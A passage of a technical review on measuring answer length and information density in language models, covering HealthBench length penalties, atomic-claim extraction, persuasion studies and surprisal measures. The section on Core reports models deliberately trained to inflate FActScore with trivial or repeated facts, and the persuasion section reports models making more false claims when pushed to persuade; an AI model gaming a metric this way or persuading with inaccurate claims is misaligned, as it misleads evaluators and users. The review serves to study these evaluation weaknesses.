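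The training may have worked despite the loss of 0.9 points. In a separate test with 516 short clinical cases, a majority vote of three judge models gave the trained Apertus-70B a win rate of 89.7 percent against the original. For two of the judges, Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues found that the preference for the trained model over the original hardly grew with the difference in length. This is some evidence of better content, but it is not conclusive, because the trained model's answers were generally longer and a judge that gave every longer answer the same bonus would show no such trend.

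The HealthBench gains came mainly from completeness criteria. On four of the six models, completeness scores rose by 19 to 32 points, while accuracy scores rose by 4 to 7. Communication quality scores fell on four of the six. Longer answers that cover more but are less well written would produce this pattern, though a patient might still be better off with them.

### Where a straight line fits badly

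A linear penalty assumes that another 500 characters are worth the same to a short answer as to a long one. Cruz and Rey-Blanco give some evidence against this from MDIA, a system in which several AI agents research, write and check an answer to a medical question. Their company, TietAI, built it on Google's Gemini models. On HealthBench Professional, MDIA's average rubric score varied with the length of the answer:

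| Characters | Average score |
|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | 47 |
| 2,000–3,000 | 68 |
| 4,000–5,000 | 71 |

Moving from the shortest length band to the next adds 21 points. Moving from the 2,000–3,000 band to the 4,000–5,000 band adds only 3 points, while the penalty for the roughly 2,000 extra characters is 5.9 points. According to Cruz and Rey-Blanco, the penalty for extra text above 5,000 characters is larger than any gain in score.

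They attribute the shortest answers' low scores to missing clinical details. That is plausible, but each length band contains different questions. More than a third of the cases in Professional are designed to lead the model into a mistake, and if MDIA tended to refuse those briefly, the shortest band would contain a disproportionate share of difficult cases. A fairer test would compare answers of different lengths to the same questions.

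The linear length adjustment also extends down to zero characters. A blank answer is 2,000 characters short of the reference length, which earns a bonus of 5.9 points on Professional, 12.0 on HealthBench and 15.7 on Hard. Blank answers to every question on Hard would therefore score 15.7 if they triggered no negative criteria. The trained Apertus-70B had a raw score of 22.1 on Hard with 4,725 characters per answer. The length penalty at OpenAI's rate lowers that to 0.7, which is 15 points below the score for blank answers.

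OpenAI could fix this by giving no bonus to answers under 2,000 characters, but that would affect its own ranking. Astra's adjusted HealthBench score of 58.3 includes a net bonus of 1.4 points, so without any bonus it would be at most 56.9. GPT-5's score would also fall if some of its answers are under 2,000 characters, so we can't tell from the averages alone which model would lead.

A single penalty rate also doesn't account for what the user asked for. A model that adds 1,000 characters to the half of its answers that need them receives the same total penalty as one that adds 500 to every answer. The first model gets credit for choosing well only in its raw score. The AlpacaEval regression of Dubois and colleagues has the same weakness.

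### A benchmark that fitted its own rate

OpenAI's system cards refer readers to the HealthBench Professional paper for how it chose the penalty rates. Zhao, Yang and colleagues show one way to choose them in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (November 2026), which tested ten models on medical questions in Chinese. Some were short clinical cases with an explicit question, and others gave the model a full laboratory report and left it to find the problem.

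DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max each gave concise, ordinary and detailed answers to 406 of the cases. DeepSeek's median answer grew from about 506 characters to 1,905, and Qwen's from 824 to 2,519. Both models' scores rose with length, even though a single safety-critical error cancels all the points for a case, which should make longer answers riskier. The risk was small because such errors were rare across the ten models.

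Zhao and colleagues calculated a slope for each model on each type of case, and the four slopes averaged 5.75 points per 1,000 characters, or about 2.9 per 500. This is close to OpenAI's 2.99, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because a Chinese character usually carries more information than an English letter.

Applying the penalty to all ten models did not change their order on the laboratory reports. On the short cases, the Spearman correlation between the rankings with and without the penalty was 0.93. Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro's score fell from 45.3 to 40.7, and it lost second place to Kimi-K3. GPT-5.6 Sol took fifth place from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Baichuan-M4, a medical model, stayed first, scoring 65.8 both before and after the penalty.

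Changing the prompt is a better way to measure the effect of length than comparing different models, because the model's knowledge stays the same. But a request for detail adds content as well as words. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their slope measures both effects together, so the penalty can remove credit for useful content, as the leaderboard corrections can. They also point out that they measured the slope on two models and applied it to ten, and they present the adjusted scores only as a check on the ranking.

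A better estimate of how many points padding earns would need answers with extra text that adds nothing useful. An accurate grader should give such text almost no rubric points, so the estimated rate would be close to zero. A rate like OpenAI's is closer to a measure of whether a model earns more points than a typical model would at the same length.

### Writing to the penalty

OpenAI did not tell its models about the penalty in their prompts. But the formula is public, and Cruz and Rey-Blanco changed MDIA in response to it. They told the part that writes the answer to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters, and the part that checks it to trim the text to 3,000. They told both parts to cut introductions and filler but keep doses, thresholds and warning signs.

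The average answer shrank from 4,383 characters to 2,789, and the score with GPT-5.4 as grader rose from 61.7 to 62.7. This gain is small compared with the sampling error, which Cruz and Rey-Blanco put at about 2.3 points for a single score. The shorter answers avoided about 4.7 points of penalty. If both scores include the penalty, as their account implies, the raw score must have fallen by about 3.6 points, so the trimming removed some content that the rubric rewarded. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as grader, the reported score fell from 67.7 to 65.9. A footnote in the paper gives this change as a rise, but the abstract and the main results agree on 65.9 for the shorter version.

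A busy doctor may well prefer an answer that is 36 percent shorter, even if it loses a few rubric points, but OpenAI's rate is a correction for a test and isn't based on the value of a doctor's time. A developer who optimizes for the adjusted score would still include a sentence only if its expected gain at least offsets the length penalty. For a 100-character sentence, that penalty is 0.29 points on Professional and 0.60 on HealthBench, so the same warning about a drug interaction could be worth including on Professional but not on HealthBench.

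OpenAI's newer models have also given shorter answers on HealthBench, from 4,222 characters for GPT-5.1 to 1,760 for Astra. This is weak evidence that OpenAI trained them to suit the penalty. Users may have disliked GPT-5.1's long answers, and the newest models still write more than 3,000 characters on Professional. An average close to 2,000 isn't evidence of this either, because the formula doesn't treat that length differently, and a model that could cut more text without losing points would score higher by doing so. It would be more useful to check whether the models' answers to health questions shortened more than their answers to similar questions on other subjects.

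## Counting claims per token

A length penalty lowers an answer's score as much for a useful sentence as for an equally long empty one. Dividing the number of claims in an answer by its length should help distinguish useful text from padding. The usual unit is the atomic claim, a statement small enough to be true or false on its own, and language models can now extract such claims from thousands of answers. Researchers can use the ratio to compare answers if they extract the claims from all of them with the same procedure. A single answer's ratio means little in isolation, because two reasonable procedures can give results that differ by a factor of two to four on the same text.

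### From a text to a ratio

Measuring claim density takes five steps.

1. Split the text into atomic claims.
2. Restore missing context, so that each claim makes sense alone.
3. Drop claims that nobody could check, such as opinions and advice, along with duplicates.
4. Check the remaining claims against a reference, such as Wikipedia or search results, and keep the ones it supports.
5. Divide by the number of words or tokens.

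Here is a passage of 25 words:

> The Eiffel Tower is a stunning iron tower in Paris. It opened in 1887, is about 330 metres tall and stands in the French capital.

The date is wrong, since the tower opened in 1889. "Stunning" is an opinion, and the last clause repeats the location. Suppose a coarse rule extracts one claim per verb, with the details attached, while a fine rule extracts one claim per property.

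| Claims left after each step | Coarse rule | Fine rule |
|---|---|---|
| Split the text | 4 | 7 |
| Replace "It" with "The Eiffel Tower" | 4 | 7 |
| Drop the opinion | 4 | 6 |
| Drop the repeated location | 3 | 5 |
| Drop the false date | 2 | 4 |
| **Supported claims per 100 words** | **8** | **16** |

Under the coarse rule, "The Eiffel Tower is an iron tower in Paris" is one claim. The fine rule splits it into three: the Eiffel Tower is a tower, it is iron, and it is in Paris. The density doubles even though the text stays the same. The share of claims that are true changes much less, from two thirds to four fifths, because finer splitting raises both the number of true claims and the total.

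Published tools differ in the same way. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses a two-sentence example about France, where the second sentence gives the population with a date and an exclusion. VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) keeps that sentence whole and finds two claims in the passage. RefChecker, which writes every claim as a subject, a relation and an object, finds four.

A coarse claim is false if any detail in it is wrong, while a fine claim can lose the context that made it true. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, give the example of "John Smith supports government regulations", which comes from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. A fact-checker might find that Smith opposes regulation of something else and reject a claim that was true in context. To avoid this, *The Warrant Gap* (2026) proposes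 scoring each piece of evidence against the full original claim.

There is also no natural point at which to stop splitting a sentence into claims. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" divides into one claim about each state, but it also contains the claim that California exists.

### Nuggets, FActScore and F1@K

Researchers faced the counting problem long before chatbots. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs TREC, which evaluates search and question-answering systems. NIST's *Proceedings* for 2003 describe a track with three types of question, including definition questions. Hildebrandt, Katz and Lin (2004), who entered a system, explain that the goal for these was to return as many relevant "nuggets" of information about a subject as possible.

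For each question, assessors listed the nuggets they wanted and marked each as vital or merely acceptable. Recall was the share of vital nuggets that an answer contained. Precision should have been the share of an answer's nuggets that were on the list, but calculating that requires counting everything else in the answer. Voorhees reports in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* that people agreed well enough on the basic concepts to calculate recall, but that precision was more problematic.

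The track replaced precision with a length allowance of 100 characters for every listed nugget in the answer:

precision = 1 if the answer is within its allowance, otherwise allowance / length

An answer with four listed nuggets has an allowance of 400 characters, so at 700 characters its precision is 400/700, or 0.57. For answers longer than their allowance, precision is 100 times the number of nuggets per character, so TREC was already scoring answers by a form of information density.

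Two features kept systems from winning with short, dense answers. Precision could not rise above 1, so there was no reward for packing nuggets more tightly than one per 100 characters. The final score also gave recall much more weight:

F = 26 × precision × recall / (25 × precision + recall)

Suppose three of the four nuggets are vital and the list has five vital nuggets, so recall is 0.6 and F is 0.60. Cutting the answer to 400 characters without losing a nugget raises F only to 0.61. Adding a fourth vital nugget to the original answer in another 100 characters raises F to 0.79. Voorhees calls length a crude stand-in for precision, but it worked well enough for the scores to correlate with people's judgments of quality. The main drawback was that assessors had to write a list of nuggets, similar to a rubric, for every question.

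*FActScore* (2023) needs no list. A language model splits the answer into atomic facts, and the metric is the share of them that a knowledge source supports:

FActScore = supported facts / all facts

A model's score is the average over the questions it answers. The score measures precision directly but ignores recall, so a model can score 100 percent by stating one safe fact per question. The paper acknowledges that models may score higher by writing fewer facts.

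LongFact, a benchmark that Wei and colleagues published in 2024, adds recall up to a target of *K* facts. If an answer contains *N* claims, of which *S* have support, then

precision = S / N

recall = S / K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table below compares this score with claim density for three imaginary answers to the same request, with *K* set to 20.

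| Answer | Words | Claims | Supported | FActScore | F1@20 | Supported claims per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 5 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.10 | 20 |
| Complete | 250 | 25 | 20 | 80% | 0.89 | 8 |
| Very long | 750 | 75 | 60 | 80% | 0.89 | 8 |

Density ranks the one-fact answer far above the others, even if the user wanted an explanation. This is because density doesn't penalize omissions, and an answer's easiest claim is usually its shortest. F1@K ranks the one-fact answer last, but it doesn't distinguish the complete answer from the very long one, because recall stops growing at 20 facts and the formula doesn't include length. F1@K can therefore replace density as a measure of useful content, but not of verbosity.

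Liu and colleagues leave recall out of their metric because the choice of *K* is subjective. According to *Only Say What You Know* (2026), VeriScore sets *K* to the median number of supported claims across all the models' answers for a domain. This partly corrects for the splitting rule, because an extractor that doubles every count also doubles *K* and leaves recall unchanged. But it also makes a model's score depend on which other models are in the comparison.

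### How much extractors disagree

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner et al., 2024) applied several methods of splitting text into claims to the same biographies, 500 from each of 12 language models, and counted the claims that followed from the original sentences. The coarsest method produced an average of 20.0 such claims per biography and the finest produced 42.3, so the measured density of the same texts would differ by a factor of 2.1 between the two methods.

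Wanner and colleagues' own method was the most fine-grained. Its prompt included worked examples in which each claim stated one property of a thing or one relation between two things. Two other prompts had different instructions but used the same worked examples, and both produced about 32 claims, which suggests that the examples matter more than the instruction. Even the fine-grained methods could have split the text further, since none of them separated the day, month and year of Alfred Hitchcock's death.

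Metropolitansky and Larson found a wider range. They used GPT-4o to run four extraction methods on 6,490 sentences from Microsoft Copilot answers. The methods included Claimify, which they developed; SAFE, which Wei and colleagues built for LongFact; and DnD, which splits sentences and restores context in a single prompt.

| Method | Claims extracted | Sentences with a claim | Claims per such sentence | Claims that follow from the text |
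|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,475 | 40.4% | 2.85 | 99.2% |
| Claimify | 12,533 | 58.3% | 3.31 | 99.0% |
| SAFE | 24,185 | 98.7% | 3.78 | 96.6% |
| DnD | 29,036 | 96.5% | 4.64 | 89.1% |

DnD found almost four times as many claims as VeriScore, mainly because it found claims in 2.4 times as many sentences. It also split sentences more finely, making 1.6 times as many claims per sentence. Human annotators found a checkable claim in 63 percent of sentences. VeriScore missed about a third of those, while DnD extracted claims from nearly all the sentences where annotators found none.

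VeriScore's low count is partly deliberate. Song and colleagues designed it for answers that mix facts with advice and opinion, where trying to verify every statement makes little sense. *VeriFastScore* (2025), which presents a faster version, defines a verifiable claim as a single event or state with all the modifiers needed to identify what it refers to. Because this definition keeps dates and places attached to the event or state, it also produces fewer, longer claims.

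Extractors can rank the same answers differently because they differ in what they count, not only by a constant factor. For example, suppose answers A and B are equally long and have ten sentences each. A has nine factual sentences with two claims each and one sentence of advice. B has five factual sentences with three claims each and five sentences of advice. An extractor that skips advice finds 18 claims in A and 15 in B. One that also extracts three claims from each sentence of advice finds 21 in A and 30 in B, which reverses the order.

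Claim counts also depend on which model extracts the claims. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims in peer reviews, compared extractors using F1, which combines precision (the share of extracted claims that are right) with the share of reference claims found. GPT-5-mini scored 0.915 and Qwen3-4B, a small open model, scored 0.707. Qwen's precision was 0.889, so it must have found only about 60 percent of the reference claims. The benchmark uses Qwen anyway because cost matters most at the extraction step. According to *CREDENCE* (2026), giving each model its own prompt had created gaps of up to 0.14 in a similar score.

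### Agreement between people and between runs

Human annotation does not provide a firm standard for how many claims a text contains. For *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025) wrote detailed guidelines for splitting German administrative documents into claims and revised them several times. Agreement still varied widely between two human annotators, between people and models, and between models. The annotators differed most in how finely they split conditions and lists joined by "and". As an example, Schmidt and colleagues ask how many facts there are in "The dog was brown and very tall".

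Other projects report much better agreement between annotators. *Structured Claim-Level Discourse Representations for Dense Health Narratives* (2026) reports 92 percent agreement on splitting statements into atomic claims. *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026) reports that annotators agreed on the number of claims per sentence in 93 percent of shared cases. Neither figure is corrected for chance agreement, which can be high when most sentences contain only one or two claims.

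The scholarly project also measured agreement on content using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was about 0.65 for a claim's subject and object and 0.46 for the relation between them, so people can agree on the number of claims while disagreeing about what the claims are. Metropolitansky and Larson's three annotators only had to decide whether a sentence contained a checkable claim. Their alpha rose from 0.44 to 0.72 after they discussed their disagreements.

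A language model can also extract different items from the same text on different runs. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) used the same model twice to extract legal issues from 50 court judgments, with settings meant to remove randomness. The two runs agreed with an F1 of 78.3 percent, compared with 88.1 percent for two human experts. A legal issue is a larger and vaguer unit than an atomic claim, so repeated claim extraction may be more consistent than this. Density also depends more on whether two runs find the same number of claims than on whether they find the same ones.

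Extractors rarely invent claims. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) manually checked 410 claims from 15 answers and found one that misrepresented the answer and 13 that lacked context. Verification can be very repeatable but still far from accurate. *ElementCheck* (2026) reran its verification stage three times on the same sentences, and its balanced accuracy, which gives true and false statements equal weight, stayed close to 71.5 percent. A count of supported claims therefore contains many errors even when every run gives the same total.

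The share of supported claims depends less on the choice of extractor than the count does. Liu and colleagues tested VeriScore, RefChecker and their own method on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. Across all three methods and five underlying models, the share correlated with human annotations at between 0.86 and 0.91, though it was still off by 8 to 10 percentage points on average. Wanner and colleagues also found that FActScore, which measures the share of supported claims, changed with the splitting method.

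### Trivial and repeated claims

A writer can raise any claim count without adding information. "Joe Biden is a human" makes one true claim in five words, or 20 claims per 100 words. Paraphrasing it adds to the count again unless the evaluator recognises the repetition.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Core* that this works on FActScore. They trained Mistral 7B and the much weaker GPT-2 to write biographies full of either obvious facts or repetition. Their remedy, also called Core, filters the claims before verification.

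| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetition | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetition | 35.4% | 5.4% |

By writing obvious facts, GPT-2 beat Mistral's ordinary biographies by 28 points. With Core, it scored almost zero.

Core first gives each claim *c* a weight for how surprising it is:

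weight(c) = −log P(c | background)

The background is a list of statements that are true of almost anything in the domain. For biographies, it might include that the subject is a person, breathes and is famous. A claim that follows from the list has a probability near 1 and a weight near 0. A second language model estimates the probabilities by judging how likely one statement is given another.

Core then selects the set of claims with the largest total weight, but no selected claim may imply another. If an answer contains "Collins was a pilot" and "Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11", Core can keep only one, and the more specific claim has the larger weight. Core also requires a minimum share of the selected claims to follow from the original text, which limits errors from the splitting step.

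The weights also reduce the effect of the splitting rule. Suppose a claim with a probability of 1/8 splits into two independent claims with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4. Using logarithms to base 2, the original claim has a weight of 3 and its parts have weights of 1 and 2, so the total stays the same, while a plain count would rise from one to two. Jiang and colleagues built Core to measure precision, but dividing the total weight of the supported claims by length would probably give a more robust measure of density than a count. This measure would still depend on the model's probability estimates and the contents of the background list. The weight is a form of surprisal, which other density measures calculate for individual tokens.

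Extractors can add repetition that wasn't in the original text when they restore context. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence that says the footballer Ronaldo played for Corinthians and won two trophies there. Their extractor may attach the club to each trophy, producing four units from three pieces of information. Removing the duplicate brought their scores closer to human annotations.

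### Tokens as the denominator

The amount of text in a token varies because tokenizers give frequent strings of letters their own tokens. According to *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025), a very common word is likely to get a single token even if it is long, while other words take several. An answer full of drug names or chemical terms therefore uses more tokens per word than one in everyday language, which makes its density per token look lower.

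Using one tokenizer for every model's answers, or counting words, avoids the differences between models' own tokenizers, but neither method works across languages. Tokenizers trained mainly on English usually need more tokens to express the same content in other languages. If the same ten claims take 100 tokens in English and 180 in another language, the density falls from 10 to 5.6 claims per 100 tokens. Counting words raises the density in German, where "health insurance card" is the single word *Krankenversicherungskarte*. Chinese does not put spaces between words, so the word count depends on the rule used to split the text.

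Models may also write more in one language than in another. In *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation*, average keyword density ranged from 9.67 to 20.16 across four combinations of prompt and response language, though the answers had similar meanings. Keyword density here was almost just the inverse of answer length, so the range mostly reflects differences in length.

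### Claims of unequal worth

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The most important claim is that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. An answer that included this claim and three short facts about the history of ibuprofen would contain four claims instead of one, and might well have more claims per token.

*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open version of FActScore, lists among the metric's basic assumptions that all facts are equally important. TREC's assessors avoided that assumption by separating vital nuggets from acceptable ones. *Beyond Precision* (2026) similarly gives important facts more weight in recall. Both methods require a judgment about what matters for each request. With these judgments, claim density becomes a rubric score divided by length and depends on the quality of the rubric.

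### Claims and persuasion

The largest study of how many claims models make, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 19 language models try to change the opinions of nearly 77,000 UK adults on 707 political issues. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations, and a version of it with web search rated their accuracy.

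The study uses "information density" to mean the number of checkable claims per conversation. It does not divide by length, so a conversation can be dense in this sense just by being long. *HALoGEN* (2025) likewise uses "factual density" to mean the number of atomic units per answer. Neither result can be compared directly with claims per token.

The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight persuasion strategies. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for simply telling it to be persuasive. Strategies that produced more claims generally persuaded more, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The correlation was 0.76, but with so few strategies, the 95 percent interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99.

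More claims also came with more errors. Across the study, 81 percent of claims were accurate. When told to use information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o went from fewer than 10 claims per conversation to more than 25, while its accuracy fell from 78 to 62 percent. On those figures, accurate claims roughly doubled, from about 8 to 16, but inaccurate ones rose from about 2 to more than 9. The false claims did not seem to be what persuaded people, because conditions with more of them were no more persuasive after controlling for the total number of claims.

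To validate GPT-4o's counts, two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 messages. Their average count correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87. This is good evidence that GPT-4o can identify which messages contain more claims, but not that its counts are accurate. If it counted exactly twice as many claims as people did in every message, the correlation would be 1. The sample was also spread evenly between messages with no claims and messages with ten, and such varied messages are easier to rank than messages with similar numbers of claims.

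Since models that make more claims usually write more words, the 2025 results could reflect length. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by limiting the AI, in one condition, to the speed and message length of human debaters. Its average message shrank from 294 words to 55, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the AI moved opinions by 4.2 points less.

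Conversations lasted about 6.5 turns in both conditions, so the unrestricted AI made roughly 1.9 claims per 100 words and the restricted AI roughly 3.4. The restricted AI was less persuasive, so in this comparison persuasion followed the total number of claims rather than the number per word. The slower replies may have contributed to the difference. In a separate analysis that included both claims and words, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words.

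Accuracy again mattered little to the participants. The total number of claims explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasion between conditions, compared with 75 percent for the number of accurate claims. The share of false claims had almost no correlation with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. A density measure that doesn't verify claims would also fail to distinguish accurate claims from false ones.

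### Where the comparison holds

Claims per token is most reliable for comparing two versions of one model on the same requests, such as before and after training or under two different prompts. The same extractor, with a fixed prompt, should process all the answers, and the same tokenizer should count their tokens. Averaging over several hundred answers removes much of the random variation between extraction runs, but not any systematic bias the extractor has toward one style of writing. Repeating the analysis with a coarser and a finer rule for splitting text into claims would show whether the ranking of the two versions depends on the rule.

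Different models can also be compared under the same conditions, but less reliably, because models differ in how much they mix facts with advice and extractors treat advice differently. This alone could produce a small lead in density. Reports should give the number of supported claims and the average length alongside the ratio, since a model can raise its density by leaving things out. When two answers are nearly the same length, the number of supported claims is enough to compare them.

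Densities from separate studies can be compared only if the studies used the same extractor, prompt, verification method and unit of length. The density of a single answer is unreliable, because a few decisions about how to split the answer into claims can change it substantially. Comparisons between languages lack a common unit of length.

Claims per token should also be compared separately for each kind of request. Song and colleagues found that a model's factuality score on one task does not necessarily predict its score on another, and that tasks vary in how many facts they call for. A biography consists mostly of checkable claims, while a good letter of condolence may contain almost none.

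## Measuring density from word statistics and compression

Claim counts depend heavily on how an extractor splits the text, but several other measures of density need no extraction. Some use the probability that a language model assigns to each token. Others count parts of speech, names or keywords, or measure how much a text can be shortened without losing its meaning. These measures are easy to run on thousands of answers, but none shows whether the text is true.

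### Surprisal

Surprisal measures how unexpected a token is, given the text before it:

surprisal = −log P(token | preceding tokens)

With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. A token with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 has 3 bits. The average over all tokens is one possible density score. Suppose a model gives these probabilities to a short sentence, with each word as one token:

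| | The | tower | opened | in | 1889 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Surprisal in bits | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The total is 12 bits, so the mean is 2.4 bits per token. If the sentence ends with the wrong year, 1887, and the model gives that year a probability of 1/128, the mean rises to 3.4 bits. If it ends with "teapot", with a probability of 1/65,536, the mean is 5.2 bits. The true sentence has the lowest score of the three. A long string of tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 65,536 would average at least 16 bits per token under any model, so gibberish scores much higher than any sensible answer.

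The score also depends on the measuring model and the context. A model with little information about Paris might give 1889 a probability of 1/128 too, and the true sentence would then score 3.4. If the model's input includes the user's question before the answer, an answer that repeats the question has low surprisal, because models predict copied text easily.

Many researchers instead use entropy, the average surprisal of all the tokens that could come next, weighted by their probabilities. It measures the model's uncertainty before the next token appears. In the example, the entropy at the last position is the same whether the sentence ends with 1889, 1887 or "teapot".

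Researchers disagree about whether higher entropy means denser text, so the same text could count as dense in one study and empty in another. Papers on AI reasoning usually treat higher entropy as more information. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025), a study of low-quality AI writing, calculates entropy with GPT-2, a model from 2019, and treats a higher average as a sign of lower density.

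### Uniform information density

Linguists use surprisal to study how people spread information through a sentence. The uniform information density hypothesis holds that speakers spread it as evenly as they can, because listeners can process only so much at once. One version of the hypothesis models the listener's effort as

effort ∝ Σ s(u)^k + c · N

Here *s(u)* is the surprisal of each word, *N* is the number of words, *c* is a fixed cost per word, and *k* is greater than 1. Suppose two four-word phrases each carry 8 bits and *k* is 2. If every word in one phrase carries 2 bits, its first term is 4 × 2², or 16. If three words in the other carry 1 bit each and the last carries 5, its first term is 3 × 1² + 5², or 28. The hypothesis is about how evenly a text spreads its information, so an evenly padded text could fit it well.

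Several researchers have asked whether evenness also predicts correct reasoning by AI models. In *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Gwak, Son and Kim (2025) studied Qwen3-8B on three sets of difficult mathematics problems. They split each reasoning trace (the text the model writes while working towards an answer) into steps at blank lines, then calculated the average entropy of each step and the variance across steps.

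Choosing the trace with the highest variance scored 72.2 percent on AIME 2025, a US mathematics competition, compared with 67.3 percent for the average trace and 64.4 percent for the traces with the lowest variance. The highest-variance traces also beat the average on the other two sets, by about 2 points each. These gains are small. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the 4.9-point gain over the average is about one and a half problems.

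A longer paper by the same researchers, *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (Gwak, Son and Kim, 2025), distinguishes global evenness, which is low variance across the whole trace, from local evenness, which means few sudden jumps between neighbouring steps. A jump is a change more than three standard deviations from that trace's average change. A trace whose entropy falls smoothly from high to low is globally uneven but locally even. On AIME 2025, the correct traces followed roughly this pattern on average, while the incorrect ones stayed noisy.

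The longer paper covers three models and seven benchmarks, with five traces per question in the main tests. It concludes that correct traces are locally even and globally uneven, but the evidence for local evenness is stronger. Choosing the locally most even trace beat average accuracy in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and mathematics benchmark and matched it in the other 2. Choosing the globally most uneven trace beat the average in 6, matched it in 1 and did worse in 5. On three benchmarks outside mathematics, each tested with two models, both methods beat the average in 5 of 6 cases. The shorter paper had found mixed results for local evenness.

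Trace length may explain some of this. The number of jumps is not divided by the number of steps, so a longer trace has more chances to contain one, and choosing the trace with the fewest jumps will tend to select a short one. The variance may also depend on length, because Gwak and colleagues first rescale the values in each trace to run from 0 to 1. Longer traces are more likely to contain an extreme step, which squeezes the other values into a narrower range.

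Gwak and colleagues suggest that AI reasoning differs from human speech because it has no listener. They tested this by telling two models to explain their reasoning to a listener. The traces became more uneven globally and smoother locally, the pattern the paper associates with correct answers, but accuracy fell by 4 points for both models. If listeners encourage global evenness, as the explanation assumes, the traces should have become more even globally. The result also suggests that a measure that helps pick the best of several traces may be a poor target for improving them.

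In *The Density of Thought*, Kalhan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) argue that the link between evenness and correctness depends on training. They gave 60 grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark to four ordinary Qwen2.5 models and two R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek trained on the reasoning of a larger model that had learned by reinforcement learning. They measured the variance in average surprisal across steps, then subtracted the figure for wrong answers from the figure for correct ones.

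| Model | Accuracy | Variance, correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 26.7% | −0.029 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 51.7% | +0.020 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 60.0% | −0.003 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.3% | −0.001 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 66.7% | +0.013 |
| R1-Distill 7B | 76.7% | +0.014 |

They conclude that evenness predicts correct answers in ordinary models, that this weakens with size, and that the relationship reverses in the R1-Distill models. Their figures don't support the reversal. The main evidence for the first claim is Qwen2.5 1.5B, but its difference is positive, meaning its correct answers were more uneven than its wrong ones, as in both R1-Distill models. A second table in the paper gives +0.002 for the same model and test and marks it as not significant. Only the smallest model shows a sizeable difference in favour of evenness, and it solved only 16 problems.

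The three papers therefore give different answers. The shorter 2025 paper links correct answers to global unevenness, the longer one adds local evenness, and in the 2026 paper the direction of the link depends on training. The papers agree most on R1-Distill 7B, which appears in both the longer 2025 paper and the 2026 paper. Its correct traces tended to be more uneven globally. The longer paper's results for a similar model based on Llama are mostly the opposite.

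Kalhan and colleagues also tried to control density directly. When a program interrupted Qwen2.5 3B in the middle of a step to correct its variance, accuracy fell from 60 to 8.3 percent. Asking the model for compact, symbolic notation lowered accuracy to 50 percent. They take the first result as evidence that the model needs its natural pattern of density, but the interruption itself may have caused the drop.

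### Ideas, names and keywords

Propositional idea density can be calculated without a language model by counting verbs, adjectives, adverbs, prepositions and conjunctions as an estimate of the number of ideas, then dividing by the number of words. "The old dog slept quietly under the table" has four such words out of eight, for a density of 0.50 before the method adjusts for certain word sequences. "The old dog slept very quietly and peacefully under the table" has seven out of eleven, or 0.64. The padding raised the score because adverbs count as ideas whether or not they add anything. Repeating the first sentence would leave its score at 0.50.

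Entity density is the number of different people, organisations and places that a text names, divided by its word count. It doesn't capture information that comes without a new name. If a chatbot names 20 entities in 1,000 words, its entity density is 0.02. If it then writes another 1,000 useful words about the same 20, the density halves.

Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka (2026), in *Learning Through Dialogue*, applied both measures to a chatbot's replies in 397 conversations about politics. The measures were among 11 features that together helped predict how much people's knowledge and confidence changed. The set also included sentence length and readability, so the improved predictions don't show that denser replies helped people learn.

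Keyword density can fail more completely when software limits the number of keywords it extracts. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (August 2026) compares English and Norwegian answers from five models. It defines keywords as words or pairs of words that stand out statistically in the text. The software extracted at most 30 per answer, so density depends only on length among answers that reach the limit. A 200-word answer with 30 keywords scores 15 per 100 words, while a 400-word answer with 30 scores 7.5.

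Most answers had close to 30 keywords, so ranking them by density was nearly the same as ranking them from shortest to longest (the Spearman correlation between density and length was about −1). The study's highlights still describe the denser answers as having "greater lexical efficiency".

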